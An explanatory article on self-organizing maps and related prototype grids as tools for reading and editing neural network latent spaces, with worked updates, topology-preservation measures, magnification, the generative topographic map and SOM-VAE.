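# Do self-organizing maps and similar prototype grids make learned representations easier to interpret and edit?

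## What is a prototype map, and what is claimed for it?

A self-organizing map (SOM) lays out a large body of data on a small, usually two-dimensional grid so that similar items end up close together. The Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen introduced the method in the early 1980s. It was first used for speech recognition, and later for process control, finance, bioinformatics and managing large document collections. In *Essentials of the self-organizing map* (2013), Kohonen put the number of publications on the method at over 10,000.

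Many of those maps summarise measurements of the outside world. Newer work fits the map to the internal vectors of a neural network. Researchers hope that a person can read the grid as a chart of what the network represents, and can change what the network represents by moving around the grid.

### Latent space and its unreadable coordinates

A neural network processes an input in stages, and each stage outputs a list of numbers, called a vector. The space of possible vectors at a stage is a latent space, and each input is a single point in it. In *Inverting Self-Organizing Maps*, Londei, Benati and colleagues (2026) use an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses a photograph of a face into 512 numbers and whose decoder turns 512 numbers back into a face. Changing the numbers before they are decoded produces a different face, so anyone who knew what the numbers meant could inspect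 and edit the network's representation.

The individual numbers often have no single meaning, though. Each comes from one neuron in the network, and a neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person, according to the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers have therefore turned to other units of analysis, such as directions in the latent space, or smooth curves and surfaces within it, called manifolds.

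Part of the difficulty in interpreting learned representations comes only from the choice of axes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features stored along the two axes of a plane, which is then rotated by 45 degrees. If the features are "striped" and "round", a striped thing that is not round starts at (1, 0), and a round thing without stripes starts at (0, 1). After the rotation, they are at about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second coordinate is now the same for both, so it no longer shows which feature is present. The rotation loses no information, and the distance between the two points stays the same. A method that uses only distances is therefore unaffected by the rotation, which is a good reason to try one.

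Distances cannot resolve every ambiguity caused by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. Shi and colleagues place three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. When all three are equally active, their contributions cancel and the latent vector is zero, just as it is when none is active. A map of that plane would have to put both cases in the same place, and no other method of reading the plane could distinguish them either.

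### Prototypes, cells and the grid

A prototype is a reference vector in the latent space that stands for the inputs nearest to it. A few hundred prototypes might stand for many thousands of faces. The list of prototypes is called the codebook. The prototype closest to a latent vector x is called x's best-matching unit, or winner. The points that share a best-matching unit form a cell, known in geometry as a Voronoi cell. With Euclidean distance, the borders between cells are flat because every point on a border is equally far from two prototypes.

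A SOM adds a grid and gives each prototype a fixed position on it, such as row 3, column 7. During training, the prototype's vector moves through latent space, but its grid position doesn't change. Any two prototypes are therefore separated by two distances, one in latent space and one on the grid. Training is meant to couple these distances, as *SOM-VAE* (2018) puts it in an appendix. Kohonen gives the typical grid size as a few dozen to a few hundred positions.

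Honkela's *Description of Kohonen's Self-Organizing Map* illustrates the method with colours. Each colour is represented by its amounts of red, green and blue, so chocolate is (210, 105, 30). A 7-by-11 map is trained on a list of these triples. The grid starts with random colours, and by the end of training similar colours are in neighbouring positions.

### One update by hand

Training takes one input at a time, finds the winner, and then moves every prototype according to a single rule. In the notation of Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2024), in *Self-Organising Neural Discrete Representation Learning à la Kohonen*, the rule is:

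w_k ← w_k + β · A(k∗, k) · (x − w_k)

Here x is the current input, w_k is the vector of prototype number k, and k∗ is the number of the winner. The difference x − w_k is the arrow from the prototype to the input, and the positive learning rate β sets how far along that arrow a prototype can move. The neighbourhood function A(k∗, k) equals 1 for the winner and shrinks towards 0 for prototypes further from the winner on the grid.

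As an example, a chain of three prototypes starts at w₁ = 0, w₂ = 10 and w₃ = 4, with single numbers as latent vectors to keep the arithmetic simple. The chain is out of order because its middle prototype has the largest value. β is 0.5, and A is 1 for the winner, 0.5 for its immediate neighbour and 0 two steps away. The input x = 1 is at distances 1, 9 and 3 from the three prototypes, so prototype 1 wins.

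- Prototype 1 moves to 0 + 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0) = 0.5.
- Prototype 2 moves to 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 10) = 7.75.
- Prototype 3 stays at 4, because its neighbourhood value is 0.

Prototype 3 was much closer to the input than prototype 2 was, and yet prototype 2 is the one that moved. Only the position on the grid decides which prototypes travel with the winner. If the same input arrives again, the effect accumulates:

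| Times x = 1 has arrived | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.75 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 6.06 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 4.80 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 3.85 | 4 |

After four rounds, the chain is in ascending order. Real training mixes many inputs, and some make the chain less ordered. Honkela concedes that individual changes may contradict one another and that the order is their net result.

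### Why the neighbourhood shrinks, and what happens without one

Kohonen recommends a batch version of the algorithm for practical work because it converges faster and needs no learning rate. At each step, it sets each prototype to a weighted average of the whole data set, where a data point's weight is the neighbourhood value between that prototype and the point's own winner.

In this version, the neighbourhood's role is easy to see at its two extremes. If A equals 1 everywhere, all points count equally for all prototypes, so every prototype lands on the overall mean of the data and the map collapses to a single point. If A is 1 for the winner and 0 for everything else, each prototype lands on the mean of its own cell. This is k-means, the standard clustering method, which alternates between assigning points to their nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points. Irie and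 colleagues note that the one-at-a-time rule likewise reduces to an online form of k-means. In the worked example, k-means would have left prototype 2 at 10 however often the input arrived, and the chain would have stayed out of order.

Training therefore starts with a wide neighbourhood and narrows it over time. The wide neighbourhood moves whole regions of the grid together, which settles the overall layout, and the narrower one then lets each prototype fit its own patch of data. Kohonen suggests starting with a width of about half the grid's diameter and reducing it to a fraction of that over roughly 1,000 steps, followed by perhaps ten times as many steps for fine adjustment.

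Practice differs on how far to shrink the neighbourhood. Kohonen warns that its width must not reach zero, because the process then loses its power to order the prototypes, and advises keeping it above half the grid spacing. With his bell-shaped neighbourhood function, exp(−d²/2σ²) for grid distance d and width σ, a final width of one half still gives each adjacent prototype about 14% of the winner's update. Irie and colleagues use a schedule under which the neighbours' share tends to zero. Their late training is therefore effectively k-means, and any order in the finished grid remains from earlier steps.

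A SOM also gives up some accuracy in representing the data in exchange for its ordered layout, so the layout needs to be useful. The usual measure of this accuracy is the quantization error, the average distance between data points and their best-matching prototypes. Kohonen and Honkela (2007), in *Kohonen network*, call it a trivial fact that this error is lowest with no neighbourhood, when "no self-organizing power" remains.

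### Maps fitted afterwards and maps trained with the network

A post hoc map describes a network that is already trained. The researcher runs inputs through the network, collects the latent vectors and fits a SOM to them, without changing the network. *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps* (2023) describes maps of this kind, built from the activation vectors of a network's layers to find where the network represents particular concepts. The face map of Londei and colleagues, a 32-by-32 grid fitted to the latent vectors of a pretrained autoencoder, is also post hoc.

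A jointly trained map is learned at the same time as its network. Irie and colleagues start from the VQ-VAE, a type of autoencoder that replaces each vector from the encoder with the nearest prototype in a codebook before it reaches the decoder. They update the codebook with Kohonen's rule instead of the usual running form of k-means. The prototypes move towards the encoder's outputs, while a term in the training objective pulls those outputs towards the prototypes. *SOM-VAE* also trains the map and network together, but on time series.

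Evidence about post hoc maps does not necessarily apply to jointly trained ones, or the reverse. A bad post hoc map misdescribes the network but does not change it. In joint training, the latent space adapts to the prototypes, which may well make it easier to read, but a readable result is then little evidence of how a network trained without the map would have arranged its latent space.

### Four claims

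People who recommend prototype maps tend to make four claims together. We can call these claims order, meaning, control and credit, and each needs different evidence.

Order is the claim that neighbours on the grid hold similar vectors. Training encourages this but does not guarantee it. Kohonen and Honkela report that mathematicians have fully analysed only the one-dimensional case. Data that vary in more than two independent ways cannot fit on a two-dimensional grid without distortion, however the map is trained. Researchers have several measures of how well ordered a given map is, including topographic error.

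A map can be well ordered without its order meaning anything to a person. The algorithm treats two inputs as similar when the distance between their vectors is small. For colours, that distance roughly matches how people see them, which makes the colour example persuasive but perhaps a little misleading. Kohonen calls the cognitive meaning of similarity "very vague" and warns against using raw images as inputs, since a shift or a change of lighting can outweigh any resemblance between two pictures of the same object. Latent vectors should work better, because a trained network has already extracted features from the pixels, but those features need not be ones that people recognise. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that form a coherent unit of information inside a network but have no natural description in words, so two neighbouring cells may share a real feature that no observer can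 name.

Control concerns the decoder's output. Stepping from one prototype to the next changes the latent vector by a known amount, but that does not establish how the output will change, particularly with a post hoc map, which is fitted without the decoder. For an edit to be useful, a person must also be able to say beforehand what it will change and what will stay the same. Barez and colleagues caution that identifying an internal mechanism and confirming its causal role does not guarantee reliable control of the behaviour.

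Credit is the claim that the grid produces the benefit and that an unordered set of prototypes would not. K-means is the natural comparison because it is the same algorithm without the neighbourhood. A fair test would remove only the order, keeping the number of prototypes, the latent vectors and the editing rule the same. If the edits worked equally well, the grid might still help people find a prototype, but it would not be the reason the edits work.

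Londei and colleagues make all four claims in one paragraph. They write that neighbouring prototypes correspond to semantically similar inputs, and that the cells together form a piecewise-linear "coordinate chart of the data manifold". The data manifold is the curved region of latent space that real inputs occupy. A coordinate chart describes each position in that region with a few readable numbers, as latitude and longitude do for the Earth's surface, and a piecewise-linear chart does so using flat pieces. They say that an edit moves smoothly within a cell and changes direction predictably at a border, and that k-means cannot replicate this because its clusters have no continuity between neighbours.

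This is a stronger version of an old idea. Honkela wrote in 1998 that responses on the map become ordered "as if some meaningful nonlinear coordinate system" were being created. The "as if" was prudent because every point in a cell has the same grid position, so the grid coordinates change in jumps. Finer position has to come from the distances to several prototypes. Londei and colleagues state that recovering a point from such distances takes only enough independent reference vectors, one more than the number of dimensions, and these vectors need no grid order. Any benefit from the grid must therefore come from guiding the route of an edit. The comparison with straight-line interpolation in their face experiments cannot show whether the grid helps in this way, because it also changes the editing rule and the target.

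Irie and colleagues are much less enthusiastic. They write that, from the standpoint of machine learning, topological order has "limited practical benefits". It may help interpretation by making the codebook easy to display, they say, but other visualisation tools could do that equally well. They make this judgement in passing, since their main experimental findings concern how fast and how robustly the codebook trains, and they do not examine what people can learn from looking at it. Their remark is also about display, and being able to see a latent space does not by itself let anyone edit it. The two positions could both be right, because a grid might add little to what a person can see and still help keep an edit from going wrong.

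## When do neighbours on the grid match neighbours in latent space?

A map can fail to preserve neighbours in two ways. The first is a jump, where adjacent prototypes on the grid hold very different latent vectors, which misleads anyone who assumes that adjacent cells are alike. The second is a tear, where similar latent vectors land in distant parts of the grid. Someone who finds an interesting cell and checks only the cells around it may then wrongly conclude that the rest of the map holds nothing similar.

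### A folded chain

A tear can occur in a chain of only six prototypes. Suppose they lie, in order, at (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (2,1), (1,1) and (0,1), so that the chain runs along the bottom of a rectangle and back along the top. Each step on the chain covers a latent distance of 1, so there are no jumps. But prototypes 1 and 6 are also 1 apart in latent space, even though they are five steps apart on the chain.

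No reordering can fix this completely. Seven pairs of these points are at distance 1, but a chain of six has only five adjacent pairs, so at least two of the seven cannot be adjacent in it. A zigzag through (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0), (2,0) and (2,1) also separates two pairs, but the points in each are only three steps apart on the chain. The other option is to place all six prototypes in a straight line along the rectangle's midline, so that the chain no longer follows its height.

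The table compares the three chains on data that evenly fill a rectangle 3 wide and 2 high, with the six original points at the centres of its unit squares. Topographic error is the share of data points whose closest and second-closest prototypes are not adjacent on the chain.

| Chain | Quantization error | Topographic error | Most steps between cells that share a side | Greatest distance within a cell |
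|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folded | 0.38 | 25% | 5 | 1.41 |
| Zigzag | 0.38 | 29% | 3 | 1.41 |
| Straight | 0.53 | 0% | 1 | 2.06 |

The folded chain and the zigzag use the same six prototypes, so they have the same quantization error. The straight chain has a topographic error of zero, but it puts points from the top and bottom of the rectangle in the same cell.

### Why a flat grid cannot hold three dimensions

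The chain has trouble because it has one dimension and the data have two. A flat grid has the same trouble with data that have three or more intrinsic dimensions (independent ways of varying), however many coordinates the vectors have. Topology rules out a perfect fit because no continuous one-to-one map takes an open region of three-dimensional space into the plane. Any map of such a region onto a flat surface must merge some distinct points or separate some that are arbitrarily close, and a SOM usually does both.

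In a cubic block of 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 prototypes in latent space, every prototype is within five steps of the central one, if diagonal steps count as one. A square grid has at most 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions within 17 steps of a position, so at least 106 of the prototypes must be 18 or more grid steps from the central one.

If the data vary only slightly in the third direction, the grid can leave it out, as the straight chain leaves out height. If they vary a lot in that direction, folding the grid through the volume can bring the prototypes closer to the data, but it also creates tears. The number of coordinates does not determine which will happen, because face vectors with 512 numbers could in principle lie close to a two-dimensional surface.

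A shortage of dimensions is hard to diagnose from a single map. In *Self-Organizing Maps with Optimized Latent Positions*, Ubukata, Notsu and Honda (2026) mapped 70,000 images of handwritten digits onto a 16-by-16 grid with their own variant of the SOM. Some digit classes overlapped, and the researchers suggest that a fixed two-dimensional grid cannot fully separate them. They may be right, but they used raw pixels, which Kohonen advises against, and did not try a three-dimensional grid on the same images.

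### The topographic product

Bauer, Pawelzik and Geisel, in *A Topographic Product for the Optimization of Self-Organizing Feature Maps*, did vary the grid. Their measure compares each prototype's neighbours on the grid with its neighbours in latent space. For prototype j and its k-th nearest neighbour, it uses two ratios:

- Q₁(j, k) is the latent distance from j to its k-th neighbour on the grid, divided by the latent distance to its k-th neighbour in latent space.
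- Q₂(j, k) is the grid distance from j to its k-th neighbour on the grid, divided by the grid distance to its k-th neighbour in latent space.

Both equal 1 when the two neighbours coincide. The ratios then go into a running geometric mean, and the topographic product P is the average logarithm of that mean over all N prototypes and all k:

P₃(j, k) = [Q₁(j, 1) · Q₂(j, 1) · … · Q₁(j, k) · Q₂(j, k)]^(1/2k)

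P = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σⱼ Σₖ log P₃(j, k)

In the folded chain, prototype 1's second neighbour along the chain is prototype 3, at latent distance 2. If prototype 2 counts as the first neighbour in latent space, prototype 1's second neighbour there is prototype 6, at distance 1. Q₁ is then 2/1 = 2 and Q₂ is 2/5 = 0.4. Their product, 0.8, is below 1, which makes P negative. A negative P indicates that the grid has too few dimensions, and a positive P indicates that it has too many.

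Bauer and colleagues tested the measure on a square of data that were bunched together in one direction. A 128-by-2 grid folded back and forth like a Peano curve, a line that winds until it fills a square, and P was −0.031. A 16-by-16 grid was too wide and gave 0.027. The best fit was 43 by 6, at 0.001. They then mapped recordings of the ten German digits, each described by 19 acoustic features:

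| Grid | P, speaker-dependent data | P, speaker-independent data |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (a chain) | −0.156 | −0.229 |
| 16 × 16 | −0.028 | −0.036 |
| 7 × 6 × 6 | 0.019 | 0.007 |
| 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 | 0.037 | 0.034 |

A three-dimensional grid fit best both times, though only narrowly for the speaker-dependent data. A speech recogniser built on a three-dimensional map of the same data was also more accurate, at 79.5% against 72.5% for one built on a two-dimensional map of similar size. But a three-dimensional grid is much harder to display, so someone who wants a readable chart may have to accept the worse fit of a two-dimensional one.

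The measure has two limitations. P multiplies the ratios together, so a Q₁ above 1 can cancel a Q₂ below 1, and P can be near zero even when there are violations in both directions. It also uses only the prototypes and ignores the data. If all the data lay on the U-shaped line that the folded chain follows, the chain would be an excellent map, but P would be the same as for the filled rectangle. Forest, Azzag and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey and Implementation of Performance Metrics for Self-Organized Maps*, therefore consider it limited to data without curvature. They describe a successor, the topographic function, which counts pairs of cells that touch in the data but are more than k steps apart on the grid.

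### Topographic error

Topographic error also uses the data. Kiviluoto (1996), in *Topology preservation in self-organizing maps*, introduced it as a measure of the map's continuity. For N data points,

TE = (1/N) · Σᵢ u(xᵢ),

where u(xᵢ) is 1 if the best and second-best prototypes for xᵢ are not adjacent on the grid, and 0 if they are. In the folded chain, the point (0, 0.4) is 0.4 from prototype 1 and 0.6 from prototype 6. Those two are not adjacent, so the point counts as an error. Data on the U-shaped line would produce almost no errors.

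This measure detects tears but gives them all the same weight. The folded chain has a lower error (25%) than the zigzag (29%), even though its tear is longer. Forest and colleagues also describe a combined error, which is the distance from a point to its winner plus the length of the shortest route from the winner to the runner-up through grid neighbours. For the point (0, 0.4), the combined error is 0.4 + 5 = 5.4 on the folded chain but only 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 on the zigzag.

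Topographic error can miss jumps altogether. If the data form two distant clusters, a point's two nearest prototypes will usually both be in its own cluster, so the long grid step between the clusters isn't counted.

The score also depends on the grid. The library described in *torchsom* (2025) gives each position up to eight neighbours on a square grid and up to six on a hexagonal one. Under the eight-neighbour rule, all positions on a 2-by-2 grid are adjacent, so the topographic error is zero wherever the prototypes lie. Scores are therefore comparable only between grids of the same size and shape.

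Topographic error is still in common use. *Self-Organizing Maps for the Exploration and Classification of X-Ray Sources* (2026) reports 0.037 for a 40-by-40 map of astronomical sources, so for about one source in 27 the two closest prototypes are not neighbours on the grid. Topographic error settled early in training, while quantization error kept falling slowly until training stopped at a million iterations. This fits the usual account of training, in which the wide early neighbourhood sets the layout. *ClimateSOM* (2025), a tool for exploring climate simulations, replaced topographic error with a smoothness measure because topographic error did not capture the smoothness needed for a readable display. The benchmark in *FloatSOM* (2026) uses quantization error as its primary measure, on both training and held-out data. Low error on held-out data shows that the prototypes generalise, but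 quantization error does not measure the order of the grid.

An average over the whole map can also hide where the errors are. *Statistical tools to assess the reliability of self-organizing maps* points out that the usual measures are global and test whether the map as a whole is unfolded or has twists such as the "butterfly effect". A topographic error of 0.037 could come from scattered points or from one long tear through the region a user cares about, and marking the points with errors on the grid would show which.

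### Trustworthiness and continuity

Two measures from Venna and Kaski distinguish jumps from tears. *Local multidimensional scaling with controlled tradeoff between trustworthiness and continuity* defines a projection as trustworthy if points shown close together are also close in the original data, and continuous if points close in the original data are shown close together. Jumps lower trustworthiness and tears lower continuity.

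The calculation uses ranks. Each point i has k nearest neighbours on the map and k nearest neighbours in latent space. An intruder is a point j that belongs to the map's list but not to the latent one. If r(i, j) is the rank of j by latent distance from i, then

T(k) = 1 − 2/(N·k·(2N − 3k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k),

where the inner sum runs over the intruders of i. With k = 5, an intruder that is really the 12th-nearest point adds 7 to the sum, and one that is the 400th-nearest adds 395. Continuity uses the same formula with the map and latent space exchanged, so it penalises missing neighbours.

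These scores look better than they are because a map with random neighbourhoods would still score about 0.5 on either measure, as Kaski, Nikkilä and colleagues estimated in *Trustworthiness and metrics in visualizing similarity of gene expression*. A randomly chosen intruder is on average halfway down the ranking, so it incurs about half the maximum penalty.

Ties for nearest neighbour are a further difficulty with a SOM, because all points in a cell have the same grid position. Forest and colleagues include all the tied points and adjust the weights, and they mention four published ways of handling ties. Two programs that handle ties differently can therefore give the same map different scores.

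According to Venna and Kaski, every nonlinear projection has to compromise between the two properties. In *Local multidimensional scaling*, they compare the choice to that between precision and recall in a search engine, and argue that trustworthiness is often more important because viewers notice the proximities that a picture displays. Trustworthiness is probably also the safer priority for someone who edits by stepping from cell to cell, since a tear makes some destinations hard to find but a jump changes the representation much more than the grid suggests.

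### Order against accuracy

The three chains show a trade-off between order and quantization error. Forest and colleagues illustrate it with a chain fitted to a two-dimensional strip, where a winding chain approximates the data better than a straight one but has a higher topographic error.

The conflict between preserving neighbourhoods and representing the data accurately is weaker on less contrived data. Ubukata and colleagues compared several methods on a saddle-shaped surface, which a flat grid should fit well. Their own method had the best trustworthiness and continuity (0.9986 and 0.9992, against 0.9945 and 0.9952 for the batch SOM) but also the worst quantization error (0.0102, against 0.0089 for the batch SOM). Another variant matched the batch SOM's trustworthiness and continuity to four decimal places with a quantization error of only 0.0057, so the batch SOM could have been considerably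 more accurate without scoring worse on either measure. The tuning may explain some of this, because it optimised trustworthiness and continuity and used quantization error only to choose among the finalists.

On a set of 1,797 small digit images, their method had the best quantization error and continuity but the lowest trustworthiness. The batch SOM scored 0.987 for trustworthiness and 0.966 for continuity on these images, whereas its two scores were almost equal on the saddle. Lower continuity is expected when a flat grid folds through data with more dimensions.

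Other methods can also produce an ordered picture without the neighbourhood rule. In a study of artificial clusters, Flexer ran k-means and then placed the cluster centres on a plane by Sammon mapping, which tries to preserve the distances between points. SOMs did significantly worse than this combination on quantization error, cluster recovery and topology preservation. The two approaches are not fully comparable, because Sammon mapping can put centres anywhere on the plane, while a SOM has to use fixed grid positions.

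### Equal grid steps, unequal latent steps

Even a map without tears has steps of uneven length. Training draws prototypes towards the data, so crowded regions of latent space get more of them and take up more of the grid. This effect is known as magnification. For one-dimensional maps it follows a power law:

prototype density ∝ (data density)^α

Prototype density is proportional to data density raised to a power α, which *Winner-Relaxing Self-Organizing Maps* gives as 2/3 for Kohonen's algorithm. Villmann and Claussen explain in *Magnification Control in Self-Organizing Maps and Neural Gas* that this value holds when the neighbourhood is much wider than one grid step and much narrower than the chain, and that α falls to 1/3 as the neighbourhood width shrinks to zero. If one region has eight times the data density of another, its prototypes are four times as dense at α = 2/3 and twice as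 dense at α = 1/3. One chain step in the denser region therefore covers a quarter of the latent distance it covers in the sparser region at α = 2/3, and half at α = 1/3.

Villmann and Claussen stress that these results for the SOM hold only in one dimension, so the exponents do not automatically apply to an ordinary flat grid. K-means, which has no grid, also places more prototypes where data are dense, with the same exponent of 1/3 in one dimension, so the grid alone does not explain the uneven spacing. But readers may take the equal spaces drawn on a grid literally, a risk that k-means avoids because it produces no picture.

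A rare kind of input may get only a few cells, however distinctive or important it is. Villmann and Claussen describe ways to correct for this, such as making the learning rate proportional to the local data density raised to a power m, which multiplies α by m + 1. Setting m = −1 makes α zero, so the prototypes are evenly spaced regardless of density. The method requires estimating the data density, which can make training unstable.

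Bishop, Svensén and Williams (1997), in *Magnification Factors for the SOM and GTM Algorithms*, note that magnification also hides gaps, so well-separated clusters look more uniform on the map than they are. The traditional remedy is to shade the grid by the distances between neighbouring prototypes. Bishop and colleagues wanted a continuous measure of the stretching instead, which requires a surface defined between grid positions as well as at them.

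### The generative topographic map

Such a surface is the starting point of the generative topographic map (GTM), which Bishop, Svensén and Williams (1997) proposed in *GTM* as a principled alternative to the SOM. A SOM has separate prototypes that training coaxes into order. A GTM has a flat sheet and a smooth function y that places each point x of the sheet in the space of the data:

y(x) = W·φ(x)

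Here φ(x) is a list of fixed, overlapping bell-shaped functions, and W is a matrix of adjustable weights. The prototypes come from a regular grid of points on the sheet. Each prototype is the centre of a round Gaussian in data space, and the model treats the data as draws from an equally weighted mixture of these Gaussians.

Training alternates between computing the probability that each cloud produced each data point and adjusting W and the clouds' common width to fit the data better, given those probabilities. Each round raises the likelihood of the data until it reaches a local maximum. Bishop and colleagues contrast this with the SOM, for which other researchers had proved that no such objective function exists. The GTM also needs no hand-set schedule for shrinking the neighbourhood, because the patch of grid positions that share responsibility for a data point shrinks by itself. On 1,000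 simulated measurements from an oil pipeline, training took 1,058 seconds, against 1,011 for a batch SOM with a bell-shaped neighbourhood and 305 for one with a simpler neighbourhood.

Since y is continuous, points that are close enough on the sheet must map to nearby points in data space. Bishop and colleagues conclude that the GTM preserves neighbourhoods automatically, but continuity guarantees this only from sheet to data. A smooth sheet can still fold, as the six-prototype chain does, and bring distant parts close together. Continuity also does not limit how far the sheet stretches between two grid points, so neighbours on the grid can still be far apart in data space.

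Folds also cause problems when going from data points to grid positions. A common way to show a data point on a GTM is to plot the average of the grid positions, weighted by the probability that the point belongs to each. On the folded chain, a point at (0, 0.5) would belong equally to positions 1 and 6. Its average position would be 3.5, which corresponds to (2, 0.5), at the opposite end of the rectangle. Bishop and colleagues warn that the average can be very misleading in such cases, and suggest also plotting the most probable position. A large difference between the two is a sign of a fold.

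In tests by Ubukata and colleagues, the GTM scored higher than the batch SOM on the average of trustworthiness and continuity for 10 of 16 data sets, lower for 5, and the same for 1. Part of this lead may come from the GTM's continuous positions, which avoid the ties that a SOM's cells create.

The clearer advantage is that the stretching of a smooth sheet can be calculated. Write g for the 2-by-2 matrix with entries

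gᵢⱼ = Σₖ (∂yₖ/∂xᵢ)·(∂yₖ/∂xⱼ)

The magnification factor √(det g) is the ratio of the area a small patch of the sheet covers in data space to the patch's area on the sheet. If y stretches the sheet threefold along one axis and twofold along the other, g has 9 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the factor is √36 = 6. The eigenvectors of g give the directions of greatest and least stretching, which cannot be determined from the factor alone.

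Bishop and colleagues also applied this calculation to the batch SOM. Each batch update sets the prototypes to weighted averages of the cell means, and the same weighting defines a point for every position between prototypes. The resulting surface is smooth only while the neighbourhood has some width. As the width approaches zero, it becomes a set of plateaus with sudden jumps between them, and the calculation stops being informative.

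They tried both methods on body measurements of 200 rock crabs, 50 males and 50 females from each of two species. The species formed separate clusters, and the sheet was strongly stretched between them. The plain grid would not show this stretching.

A decoder also stretches space. *Metrics for Deep Generative Models* (2017) applies the same magnification factor to deep networks with two latent dimensions. The factor describes the function a network has learned, which may differ from the shape of the data. *Atlas Gaussian processes on restricted domains and point clouds* (2025) tests this on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface whose true stretching is known exactly. A smooth statistical model roughly reproduced the true pattern, but an autoencoder's pattern was less smooth and deviated notably from it.

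## How is a map trained together with a neural network, and what does it cost?

A post hoc map has to fit the latent space as it is, so a flat grid tears or stretches wherever the space has the wrong shape for it. Joint training can change the space as well. Models of this kind minimise a sum of two losses, which *SOM-CPC* (2022) writes in general form as

L = L_task + α · L_topo

The task loss is usually the error in reconstructing the input, and the topographic loss measures how poorly the map fits the latent vectors. The latent space that allows the best reconstruction is unlikely to be the one that a small grid fits best, so the weight α sets the trade-off between the two losses.

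### SOM-VAE, term by term

Fortuin, Hüser and colleagues proposed one of the first of these models in *SOM-VAE*. For each input x, it takes three steps:

1. The encoder turns x into a latent vector z_e.
2. The model finds the prototype nearest to z_e. This winner's vector is z_q.
3. The decoder turns both vectors back into data, z_e into x̂_e and z_q into x̂_q.

The loss for one input is

L = ‖x − x̂_q‖² + ‖x − x̂_e‖² + α‖z_e − z_q‖² + β Σ ‖e − sg[z_e]‖²

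The sum runs over the prototypes e directly above, below, left and right of the winner on the grid. The symbol sg stands for a stopped gradient, which means that training treats z_e as a constant in that term. Each term changes different parts of the model:

| Term | Name | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| ‖x − x̂_q‖² | Discrete reconstruction | Decoder and winner |
| ‖x − x̂_e‖² | Continuous reconstruction | Decoder and encoder |
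| ‖z_e − z_q‖² | Commitment | Encoder and winner |
| Σ ‖e − sg[z_e]‖² | SOM loss | The winner's grid neighbours |

A one-dimensional example shows why the gradient is stopped. Suppose z_e is 2, the winner is at 3 and one of its grid neighbours is at 7. The gradient of a squared distance is twice the distance, so with equal weights the winner pulls the encoder's output upwards with a strength of 2. Without the stop, the neighbour would add a pull of 10, and the output would move mainly towards a prototype that does not represent it. With the stop, the neighbour still moves towards the output but does not pull on it. This copies the classical algorithm, in which prototypes move towards the data and the data stay fixed.

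The continuous reconstruction, decoded directly from z_e, gives the encoder a gradient of its own. This is needed because a tiny change in z_e usually leaves the winner the same, so x̂_q does not change and its error gives the encoder no gradient. The VQ-VAE, the codebook autoencoder on which SOM-VAE builds, handles this by computing the gradient at z_q and applying it at z_e. That works when the two points are close, but SOM-VAE has far fewer prototypes, so the points are further apart and the copied gradient may be wrong.

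Training a map together with a neural network adds more settings to tune. Fortuin and colleagues report that the weights need careful balancing so that the parts of the model converge at about the same rate. They used 2,000 steps of automated search, with reconstruction error as the measure of performance.

### What the clustering scores measure

Fortuin and colleagues tested the model on MNIST, the set of 70,000 handwritten digits from the previous section, and on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows clothing. Both have ten classes. Training does not use the class labels, which are used only to score the resulting cells.

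Purity is the share of images that carry the most common label in their cell. If a cell holds 40 threes and 10 eights, 40 of its 50 images count as correct. Normalized mutual information (NMI) also penalises the use of many cells:

NMI = 2·I(C, Ω) / (H(C) + H(Ω))

Here I(C, Ω) is the information that an image's cell gives about its class, and H(C) and H(Ω) are the entropies of the classes and cells, which measure how evenly the images spread over them. With 16 prototypes, the average scores over ten runs were:

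| Method | MNIST purity | MNIST NMI | Fashion purity | Fashion NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.690 | 0.541 | 0.654 | 0.545 |
| Standard SOM | 0.406 | 0.342 | 0.413 | 0.475 |
| SOM trained by gradient descent, no network | 0.653 | 0.519 | 0.606 | 0.514 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.538 | 0.409 | 0.611 | 0.517 |
| SOM-VAE with copied gradients | 0.583 | 0.436 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| SOM-VAE | 0.731 | 0.594 | 0.678 | 0.590 |

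SOM-VAE has the best purity and NMI, but these scores don't measure how readable the map is, because neither formula uses the prototypes' grid positions. Randomly shuffling the finished prototypes across the grid would leave both scores unchanged but make the map useless as a chart.

The table gives good evidence that the continuous reconstruction helped training find better clusters, but hardly any that the grid did. Fortuin and colleagues conclude that the grid helped because SOM-VAE beats the VQ-VAE, but the VQ-VAE also lacks the continuous reconstruction. The version of SOM-VAE with copied gradients is a closer match to the VQ-VAE. Its purity is 0.045 higher than the VQ-VAE's on MNIST, which is less than the VQ-VAE's standard error of 0.067, and 0.055 lower on Fashion-MNIST.

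Purity also depends heavily on the number of prototypes. On MNIST, SOM-VAE's purity rose from 0.364 with 4 prototypes to 0.894 with 64, while its NMI peaked at 0.613 with 25. Scores from maps of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

### Adding time

A series of measurements, such as a patient's hourly vital signs, traces a path across the grid. SOM-VAE can learn a Markov model of these paths, which is a table of the probabilities of moving from each cell to every other. Two more terms enter the loss:

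L_transitions = −log P(z_q at time t−1 → z_q at time t)

L_smoothness = the expected value of ‖e − z_e‖² at time t, over the cells e that the table predicts

The first term raises the probability of the moves that occur in the data. The second discourages predictions of long jumps. If the table gives 90% to a prototype at distance 1 from the actual latent vector and 10% to one at distance 10, the second term equals 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 10² = 10.9, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely jump.

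Learning the table jointly did not improve it on artificial series in which one image gradually turned into others. The jointly learned table had a negative log-likelihood of 0.25 (lower is better), while a table made afterwards by counting moves between the finished cells had 0.24.

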